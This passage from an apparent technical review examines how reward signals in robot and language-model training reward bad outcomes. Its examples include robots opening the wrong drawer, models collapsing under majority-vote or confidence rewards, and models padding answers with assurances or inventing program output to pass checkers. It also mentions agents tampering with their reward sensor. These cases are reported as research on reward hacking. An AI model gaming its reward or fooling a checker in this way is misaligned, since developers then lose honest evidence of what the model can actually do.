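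The effect also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues built a matching cabinet and tested the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, running 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point difference in wrong-object failures has a wide 95% interval, from 4.2 to 25.0. Still, each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three completion policies.

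### How a good AUROC hides the fault

A static test would not have raised much concern, since Robometer distinguished successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.850 on the initial policy's 512 rollouts. However, its AUROC was only 0.539, barely above chance, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is a weighted average,

AUROC = λ · AUROC_wrong + (1 − λ) · AUROC_other,

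where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The 512 rollouts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ = 72/424 = 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, which gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

With these proportions, a reward model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would still have an overall AUROC of about 0.76. The runs that started from the second policy came close to this. Over all 20,992 rollouts from that study, the AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.372, below chance, while the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest, 13 had the wrong drawer open.

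Luo and colleagues also rescored stored rollouts with different instructions. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", the average score of rollouts in which the robot had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so Robometer would pass a test that uses unrelated instructions. When they changed it to "open the top drawer", the score of those same rollouts rose to 0.75, while rollouts in which the robot had opened the top drawer stayed near 0.60. Robometer's scores reflect whether the robot opened a drawer, but not which one. With the top-drawer instruction, RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer rollouts above the top-drawer ones, by 4.91 to 4.83 on its five-point scale.

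Measuring the AUROC against wrong-object failures separately would show the weakness, but it would not predict how much training increases those failures. In a smaller drawer experiment, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen controller, this AUROC had a correlation of 0.10 with the growth in wrong-object failures. The gap between the mean reward for these failures and the overall average had a correlation of 0.80 with that growth.

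Success eventually fell in the smaller experiment too. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes dropped from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same set-up trained on true completion reached 54 successes, so the restricted policy could do the task.

### Predicting which arrangement will fail

The drawer results fit the reweighting rule, but the rule would be more convincing if it also predicted where the fault will not appear. Luo and colleagues tested this with a stacking task in which the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The decoy is either blue or nearly the same red.

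The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked. A stack with the decoy replaced a stack with the target, whereas in the drawer task a wrong-object failure could replace any other rollout. For the stacking task, the relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of wrong and correct stacks.

Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the position the researchers call second, whichever of the two similar reds it was. Before training, they predicted that wrong stacks would increase only if the near-red decoy was in that position. They then trained three policies on Robometer in each of three arrangements.

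- With the target first and the near-red decoy second, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. Training on true success removed them, so the difference between the two rewards was 68.8 points.
- With the target second and the near-red decoy first, wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0, and success reached 88%.
- With the target first, and training on both near-red and blue decoys, wrong stacks also fell from 18% to 0, and success reached 84%. Robometer could tell blue from red, so over both decoys together it favoured the target's position.

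All three cases used the same reward model. A developer who had tried only the arrangement with the target second would have seen an excellent policy and no sign that Robometer had trouble telling the cubes apart.

### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that developers can run on the initial policy:

1. Run the initial policy once on the situations chosen for evaluation.
2. Label each rollout a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
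3. Score every rollout with the proposed reward.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to grow if their mean reward exceeds that of the rollouts they can replace.

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. In the table, the comparison group is all rollouts for the drawer and correct stacks for the cubes. The last column gives the change in wrong-object failures relative to training on the true outcome. The re-rendered reward is their repair, described below.

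| Task and reward | Mean reward, wrong object | Mean reward, comparison group | Prediction | Wrong-object failures | Difference from true reward (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Growth | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Growth | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Growth | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, second initial policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Growth | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
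| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No growth | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target first, near-red decoy, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Growth | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Cubes, target second, near-red decoy, Robometer | 0.52 | 0.73 | No growth | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target first, both decoys, Robometer | 0.45 | 0.67 | No growth | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Cubes, target first, near-red decoy, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No growth | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

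All nine predictions were right. The team made seven before training and the other two, for Robometer on the drawer with each initial policy, afterwards. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled rollouts, compared with 5,040 rollouts for a single training run, so a person could label them from videos when no simulator is available.

Choosing the comparison group takes some care. If the researchers had compared wrong stacks with all rollouts, as they did for the drawer, the check would also have predicted growth in the two Robometer arrangements where wrong stacks disappeared. They knew which comparison to use because swapping the cubes had already shown them that the policy chose by position. Someone less familiar with their policy might not know, although a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed fault.

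The check also covers only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has thought to label. It predicts the direction of a change in failures better than its size. In the main drawer study, reweighting the initial rollouts to match the reward gain predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-object failures, but the average rise across eight training runs was 10.2 points.

### Repairing the reward

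If the check predicts that the reward's errors will grow, training more gently will only slow that growth, and stopping it requires changing the reward. In the drawer runs, wrong-object failures were more common at each successive checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point.

A wrong-object failure scores well because a drawer or cube has visibly moved. Luo and colleagues removed that evidence from the images. After each rollout, they restored the simulator's state for each of the eight frames, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position, re-rendered the images and scored them with the same Robometer model. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed it in its starting position.

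On the drawer task, this re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the results for true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer more than 1 mm, and training on the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

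Re-rendering needs a simulator whose state the experimenter can edit, although the finished policy can then run on a real robot. Re-rendering also hides damage to other objects. If a robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the edited images would show the glass upright, and the policy would lose no reward for knocking it over again.

The evidence so far comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and one task on a real arm. Both simulated tasks require telling similar objects apart by position or colour, a known weakness of vision-language models. Training may increase wrong-object failures less when the objects look very different.

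### A fixed reward model becomes less accurate

Robometer could barely separate the two kinds of drawer rollout even before training. A reward model can also start out accurate and become unreliable as the policy moves to behaviour that its training data covers less well. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline over a training run.

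They trained a language model, the proposer, to suggest changes to the training recipes of smaller language models. The true value of a suggestion is how much it improves the smaller model, but measuring this requires a full training run. For a mid-sized example, they estimate that testing every suggestion during reinforcement learning would cost over $16 million. They therefore gave another language model, GPT-6 Sol, the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt and used its predictions of the improvement as the reward.

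In one version of the experiment, those 100 results never changed. At several points during training, Lin and colleagues had the proposer make four suggestions for each of 60 test situations, then carried out the real training runs. Training encourages suggestions that score above their group's average, so the researchers measured how often the predicted and real results put a suggestion on the same side of that average, which they call sign agreement. They also measured how many of the encouraged suggestions had real results below the average.

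| Training step | Sign agreement | Encouraged suggestions that were below average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 64 | 0.52 | 46% |
| 128 | 0.43 | 55% |

By step 64, the reward was little better than chance at identifying what to encourage, although the reward model and its prompt had not changed. Its accuracy at the start of training was a poor predictor of its accuracy 50 steps later.

One suggestion that shows how this happened was to change the amount of text processed between updates in NanoChat, a family of small models. None of the 100 experiments had tested this change. The reward model scored it between +0.7 and +1.25, but its real value on the same scale was about −1.46. The change appeared in about 30% of the proposer's NanoChat suggestions at first and in 79% by step 64.

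In the other version, Lin and colleagues paused training after steps 16, 40 and 64, ran 31 to 38 of the suggestions the reward model rated highest, and added the results to its prompt. The first batch included seven suggestions with the NanoChat change, five of which made the model worse. The predicted reward then fell to −1.66, and by step 64 only 8% of NanoChat suggestions included the change. Sign agreement over the whole run fell only from 0.68 to 0.62.

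Both versions used the same 100 results at step 16, yet sign agreement was 0.78 in one and 0.68 in the other. Differences of about 0.1 may therefore be chance, but the fall from 0.78 to 0.52 is much larger. A further test supports the idea that the old results had become inadequate. The reward model correctly ordered 49% of pairs of suggestions from step 64 when it used the original results, and 64% of the same pairs when it used the updated ones.

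The choice of which suggestions to test also mattered. On autoregressive models, testing the highest-rated ones gave an average real improvement of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 10.84 from testing a random selection. A random sample can easily miss the overrated suggestions that training is about to make more common.

### When the reward itself may be corrupt

Real training runs gave Lin and colleagues information that the reward model could not supply. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that some such outside information, or an assumption that takes its place, is necessary. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

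R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)),

where C_s describes how the reward is distorted in that state. The distortion may come from a faulty sensor, a software bug or the agent's own tampering. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum.

Without any limit on the distortion, the agent can't learn what is truly good. For any true reward R and distortion C, there is another world in which the true reward is 1 − R(s) and a different distortion produces the same observations, so the agent behaves identically in both. If it collects a true return of G over t steps in one world, it collects t − G in the other, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The household robot, for example, can't tell whether the shower reading is false or whether showering is valuable and the reward for baking cakes is false.

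Everitt and colleagues conclude that when the distortion of rewards is unlimited, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They acknowledge that this is not very surprising, because the observed rewards then have no connection to the true ones.

Limiting the distortion to a few states isn't enough to prevent large losses. In some worlds with at most two corrupt states, plenty of good ones and complete freedom of movement, an agent that maximises observed reward can stay in a corrupt state forever. Its average regret is then 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, it loses 99% of the attainable reward. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it can't tell from its observations which states are corrupt.

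Quantilisation is a partial remedy that requires no extra information. The agent picks at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06. But the method depends on false high rewards being rare. On the drawer task, the initial policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 88 successes with nearly the same average score, so a random choice among those 160 rollouts would pick the wrong drawer 45% of the time.

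An ordinary agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the shower distorts the sensor, every reading of the shower's reward comes from a distorted sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

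Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them distorts observations. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) or (1, 1), with one of the two readings false. With decoupled feedback, the agent can observe both rewards from each state. If it observes (0, 1) from both, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would mean that both states distort observations.

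More generally, suppose at most q states distort observations. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be reliable, or from more than 2q different states, because most of those observations will then be correct. If this holds for every state, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time. Careful human evaluation in the laboratory could provide the reliable observations.

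The proof assumes that an error depends on where the agent is when it receives the information. Robometer's error on the drawer task depends on the behaviour it scores, so scoring the same video in a different room would produce the same error. The simulator's joint positions would correct this error, because they record which drawer moved without relying on Robometer's interpretation of the images.

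## Language models that reward their own answers

A language model that practises mathematics can train on a simple and reliable reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Without the solution, the training system has only the model's text and the probability the model gave each word. The box-pushing robot OBELIX had the same problem, because its workstation had sensor readings but not the position of the box. Researchers have mostly used two substitutes for the solution, agreement among the model's answers and the model's confidence in them. Both are internal rewards, and either can rise while the answers get worse.

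### Rewarding the most common answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, computed a majority-vote reward in each round of training:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one.
3. Every solution that ends in this answer earns 1, and every other solution earns 0.
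4. The training algorithm makes solutions that scored above their question's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The most common answer is rewarded even if it gets half the votes or fewer. If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625, so those 20 each score 0.375 above average and the other 12 each score 0.625 below it. If all 32 agree, every solution gets the average reward, and the question no longer affects training.

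Voting makes sense because a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the exponential reweighting rule to the voting reward. A full step of training multiplies the probability of the most common answer by exp(1/β) and then renormalises. The table applies this rule to two invented questions, using a factor of 2 and assuming that the vote always picks the most likely answer. On the first question, the model initially gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On the second, a common slip initially leads to the same wrong answer 50% of the time, the correct answer comes up 30% of the time, and the rest are scattered.

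| Steps | First question, correct | Second question, common error | Second question, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 12% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% | 7% |

The average reward rises on both questions, so both learning curves would seem to show progress. With 32 solutions, the correct answer would win the second vote by luck about one time in ten at the start, but less than one time in a thousand after a single step. He et al. prove that if the most common answer never changes, its share approaches 100%. They call this *sharpening* because training amplifies a preference the model already had.

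*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, so these errors are more common where a model has more to learn. *TRUER* (2026) shows, using pools of 32 candidate answers, that the correct answer is sometimes in the pool even when the majority vote misses it.

The reward can also look accurate when the vote is wrong. Suppose 4 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 3 are correct and 25 are scattered over other wrong answers. The 25 correctly earn 0, so 78% of the rewards are right, but every solution that earns 1 is wrong. *CoRE* (2026) notes that correctly giving 0 to wrong answers preserves part of the training signal, because the model still learns to avoid many errors.

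### Rewarding confidence

Self-certainty needs no vote and no final answer. Before writing each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), a language model assigns a probability p(v) to every entry v in its vocabulary V. Self-certainty at that point is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's own:

c = −(1/|V|) Σ log(|V| · p(v)).

The reward for a solution is the average of c over its tokens. With a vocabulary of four words, probabilities of 0.25 each give c = 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The value of c does not depend on which word is right.

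### Early gains and sudden collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with the majority-vote reward on three collections of problems. As an external measure, they used accuracy on separate competition problems with known answers. For each collection, peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy. For two of them, it matched the peak from training on true answers.

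With the third, a difficult collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training with true answers. Then the internal reward jumped, the model moved sharply away from its starting point, and accuracy collapsed. The model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A similar collapse occurred with one of the other collections after more than two passes through the data.

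Always answering "1" is optimal under this reward, because the model's answers always match and it receives a reward of 1 every time. Learning to do that may be easier than learning to solve hard problems.

He and colleagues compared five internal rewards by training a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on DAPO. They tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns more | How training failed |
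|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Word probabilities far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty about each next word | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A high product of the words' probabilities | Very short answers |

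The repetition and the short answers follow from the formulas. Multiplying the word probabilities favors short answers, because if every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.35 for ten words and 0.00003 for a hundred. Averaging the log-probabilities favors long answers padded with predictable words. If a fifty-word answer has an average of −0.5, the model can raise it to −0.13 by adding 150 repeated words at −0.01 each.

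Better settings delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues found, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The starting model made a large difference. Under the majority-vote reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a Qwen model that had already learned from worked solutions kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting stayed stable only for a model specialised in mathematics, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when trained on self-certainty.

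He and colleagues argue that such training helps when the model is initially more confident in correct answers, and harms when it isn't. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong.

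### Why a wrong vote can do little harm

The invented question with the 50% error makes voting look worse than it often is, because it treats the question as if the model trained on it alone. In practice, each update combines many questions and changes parameters that they all share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that, at practical batch sizes, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for one model, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, yet the update raised the expected true reward on 82% of them.

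The errors do little harm because they mostly point in different directions and cancel. If chance reverses each true reward with probability ε, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) · G,

where G is the update from true rewards. With ε = 0.3, the update is only 40% as large but has the same direction. The result was very different when Wilson and colleagues reversed the same share of rewards by one rule for all questions, which targeted the longest correct and the shortest incorrect responses. These errors added up, and the update no longer pointed the right way. Even with ordinary voting, the run trained on true answers still ended ahead.

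He et al. found that training was less stable on larger training sets, even though errors might be expected to cancel across more questions. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 DAPO problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently raised the internal reward while lowering accuracy.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a bias that all questions share, such as a preference for a particular number. In a simplified model with N questions and two possible answers to each, let zᵢ be how strongly the model leans towards one answer on question i. On average, zᵢ changes at the rate

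(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + η λ² · F̄.

Here η is the learning rate, F(zᵢ) is the push towards the answer the model already favours, F̄ is the average push over all questions, and λ is how strongly the shared bias affects each question. The first term makes the model settle on a separate answer to each question. It shrinks as the number of questions, N, grows, while the second term doesn't, so the shared bias has longer to grow before the answers settle. Above a critical N, the shared bias pulls the model to the same answer on every question. Doubling λ cuts that critical number to roughly a quarter.

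Ding tested the idea on a small network similar to a language model. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it made the network collapse again. Ding could use the theory to rank runs by their risk of collapse, but the predicted collapse rates were too low.

These rewards are therefore well suited to small sets of questions. In *test-time training*, a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without their solutions. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady, both on those problems and on a separate set. Accuracy on other problems improved even when they trained on 32 problems chosen so that almost every vote was wrong. Wilson and colleagues cite another case where test-time training raised the accuracy of the vote itself from 66.4% to 85.2%, which sharpening each question separately couldn't have done.

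The gains vary across questions, though. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model learned to solve some competition problems but got worse at others. The paper attributes the declines to training that repeatedly reinforced wrong majority votes.

### When confidence keeps rising

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Intuitor, a method whose only reward is the model's average self-certainty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Between steps 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on test problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

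On one problem, the final model was more confident in a wrong solution than an earlier version had been in a correct one. The problem requires the proper divisors of 284, which are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. The earlier version solved it with a self-certainty of 93.7. The final model computed 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 out of its list, checked the incomplete list repeatedly and gave a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.6.

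Lu and colleagues also tried simple changes to Intuitor, running each version once. Three versions ignored a random share of the solutions, and a fourth gave a reward of 1 to the two most certain of eight solutions and 0 to the rest.

| Version of Intuitor | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores 10% of solutions | 73.1% | 0% |
| Ignores 20% of solutions | 72.8% | 3.1% |
| Ignores 40% of solutions | 72.7% | 15.1% |
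| Rewards the two most certain | 75.9% | 6.1% |

All four peaked by step 30 of 115. An experimenter who saw only the first 20 or 30 steps would have had good external evidence that the reward worked.

A small example by Lu and colleagues shows how the same reward can first help and then harm. A model begins its solution in one of three ways: a wrong start with probability 80%, a correct start with 19%, or another wrong start with 1%. The reward, self-certainty, is lowest for the first and highest for the third. Training multiplies the three probabilities by 1, exp(θ) and exp(2θ) respectively and renormalises them, with θ growing over time. The correct start's probability rises to 52% at θ = 2.2 as it displaces the first, then falls to 11% by θ = 5 as the third takes over.

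The paper's own method, SIF, still uses only self-certainty, but it compares solutions at several levels of certainty before giving a reward. It sorts the certainties of a solution's tokens from highest to lowest and calculates the average in each of ten 100-token windows. One solution beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three quarters of the others. SIF ignores solutions shorter than 550 tokens and skips questions on which all the remaining solutions earn the same reward.

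In one comparison, accuracy with SIF peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%, while accuracy with Intuitor fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. This was a milder test than the runs in the table, where Intuitor's accuracy fell further. Over a longer decline, the share of correct solutions in the training batches fell from 75.2% to 71.1% with SIF and from 68.6% to 24.6% with Intuitor. SIF slows the deterioration, but its reward still contains no information about which answers are correct.

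*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) finds that training on self-certainty makes a model more certain of both correct and incorrect programs, so its certainty becomes less useful for telling them apart.

### Taking the vote from somewhere else

In ordinary majority voting, the model being trained also supplies the votes, so a change that makes its answers more uniform immediately raises its reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, weaken this loop in two ways. One version has another model rephrase each question. The vote on the rephrased question then determines the rewards for the original, and the other way round. The other version takes the votes from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes much more slowly. After each step, the teacher becomes

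α · (old teacher) + (1 − α) · (current model),

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on a 14,000-problem version of DAPO. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while MATH500 and AIME 2024 contain competition problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.2% | 71.2% | 4.6% |
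| Self-certainty | 44.8% | 68.4% | 8.9% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 9.2% |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 75.9% | 73.8% | 10.6% |
| Votes from the slow teacher | 91.9% | 77.8% | 14.3% |
| True answers | 85.1% | 83.6% | 20.6% |

The slow teacher did better than ordinary voting on all three tests and beat true answers on GSM8K, but true answers remained well ahead on the harder problems. Training with rephrased questions was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO, probably because the current model supplies both sets of votes.

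The low starting score on GSM8K also suggests that some of the early gain isn't new mathematical ability. A model that solves 71% of competition problems should solve more than 26% of grade-school ones, so it probably often failed to give its answer in the expected form. Majority voting can teach that form, but it can also lead a model to give a final answer that doesn't follow from its work. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model trained this way correctly derived 109 + 33 = 142 and then gave 0 as its final answer.

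Even more simply, Shafayat and colleagues collected votes once, from the original model, and never updated them. This made training much more stable, with accuracy comparable to ordinary voting. Keeping the votes fixed prevents drift towards a template answer, but also any improvement in the votes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the votes stayed nearly flat with a fixed teacher and rose with a slowly changing one.

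### Adding a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a third kind of internal reward. After Qwen3-4B-Base answered a GSM8K problem, they showed it the problem and its answer and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the model's log-probability for "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, closely following a run trained on true answers.

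With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with repetitions of the answer and unsupported claims that it had to be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't stop accuracy from collapsing, because the same tricks worked on most of them.

Rentschler and Roberts then included the true answer in the evaluation prompt for a random share of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of problems included the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did.

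So few answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the "Yes" probability, which becomes very negative when the evaluator is confident in "No". In an invented example, an evaluator without the true answer gives a correct solution a "Yes" probability of 0.90 and a wrong solution full of assurances 0.99. The wrong solution therefore earns log(0.99/0.90) = 0.095 more. With the true answer, the evaluator gives the correct solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.0001, so the wrong solution earns 9.2 less. If the evaluator has the true answer on 1% of problems, the average gain and loss from the wrong solutions almost cancel. At 10%, the loss is about ten times the gain.

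The experiment shows that outside information doesn't have to cover most of the training questions, but it used only one model and one collection of easy problems, so it doesn't establish 1% as a general figure. If the reward is 0 or 1, for example, a trick that works whenever the true answer is hidden loses at most 1 point each time it fails, so preventing it could take far more true answers.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used true answers to find the questions with wrong votes and gave those questions no weight, which substantially reduced collapse. This is strong evidence that wrong votes contribute to collapse, but the method requires the true answer to every question. Compilers and proof checkers, which He and colleagues recommend as sources of reward, don't become less reliable as the model changes.

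An experimenter can also use true answers to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and found that accuracy on them peaked at nearly the same training step as on the other test sets. Stopping at that step kept most of the gain. Because the set-aside problems were used to choose the model, an independent evaluation would need different ones.

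The reward curve is no substitute for such problems. The reward jumped suddenly when the model collapsed on DAPO, so a jump is a good reason to check the model. But in He and colleagues' experiment with 32 problems, the majority-vote reward also climbed quickly towards 1, and accuracy stayed high. They propose the step at which a model collapses as an efficient test of how well it would learn from true answers, and they say the test needs no true answers. Yet they define that step as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring reward accuracy requires the correct answers.

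## The argument for a separate evaluator, and the objections to it

The case for measuring performance separately from the reward has five steps:

1. The internal reward depends only on what the learning system can sense or compute.
2. Outcomes of different worth can look alike to that system.
3. Learning makes whatever scores well more common, including outcomes that score better than they deserve.
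4. A rising reward therefore doesn't establish progress on the task.
5. A measure that uses other information, and that training doesn't optimise, can reveal the difference.

### Where a reward gets its information

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an animal's reward signal arises in its brain, even though food is outside the animal. They therefore consider the usual diagrams of reinforcement learning misleading for animals, because these show the reward coming from the environment, as if it were an outside judgment. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applies the same point to machines. Designers usually build the part that computes the reward, and even when a signal comes from outside, they decide how the machine turns it into a number.

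A robot's reward depends only on the signals it receives, even when a person watches it and presses a button for each success. The button press conveys the person's judgement, which may distinguish outcomes that the robot's sensors can't. The reliability of a reward therefore depends on the information used to compute it, regardless of where the computation takes place.

### Whether outcomes have to look alike

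Better sensors can close the gap for a given task, as the Aibo's chest sensor apparently did for trapping a ball. So good and bad outcomes don't always look alike. Whether they do has to be checked for each task, and the sensor's readings alone aren't enough. For trapping, someone has to compare the readings with where the ball really was.

Even with perfect sensors, the reward can be unreliable if the scoring rule is wrong, as it was in the boat race. The argument for a separate evaluator only requires that some poor outcomes earn as much reward as better ones, whether because of the sensors or the rule.

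### When errors only slow learning

Like noisy sensor readings, scoring errors that occur by chance usually slow learning without misdirecting it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this for a language model whose answers a checker marks right or wrong. The result depends on the gap between the shares of correct and wrong answers that the checker accepts,

J = TPR − FPR.

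If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, training changes p at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. The size of J affects only the speed, and at J = 0.5 Rad and colleagues expect training to take roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. Judge B in the background section has J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A policy trained on its verdicts should eventually do as well as one trained on the truth, if those two rates never change.

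Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy on separate problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

The errors of a real internal reward can also average out. Li and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy at the same time. They compared the probability that this reward model gave to the correct digit with the probability that a fully trained reward model gave. The differences averaged close to zero throughout training and were nearly symmetric, except at the very beginning.

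Even errors that average zero can become a bias when a formula turns the probability into a reward. The common choice is the logarithm of the probability. Suppose one view of the image justifies a probability of 0.2, and the reward model says 0.1 or 0.3 equally often. The average logarithm is −1.75, whereas log 0.2 is −1.61, so the view scores 0.14 too low. For a view that justifies 0.8, errors of the same size lower the score by less than 0.01. Li and colleagues instead use

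r = max(q − p₀, 0),

where q is the reward model's probability for the correct label and p₀ is the label's probability before the agent has seen anything. Apart from the floor at zero, errors that cancel in q also cancel in r. With this reward, training was faster and reached higher accuracy, both for recognising digits and for the humanoid robot that counts objects.

However, their comparison would miss any mistake that both reward models make, because it cancels out of the difference. Both could make the same mistake because the fully trained model learned the same task from the same kind of data. Li and colleagues judged the finished policies by their accuracy against correct labels, which would expose a shared mistake.

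Errors that depend on the policy's behaviour are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added specific errors to an otherwise perfect checker.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
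| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

A model can avoid a format that the checker wrongly rejects and still learn arithmetic. With "Certainly", the models mostly put the word at the start and kept reasoning correctly. With "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and invent its output, in one case giving −33.0534 when the correct sum was 79.637.

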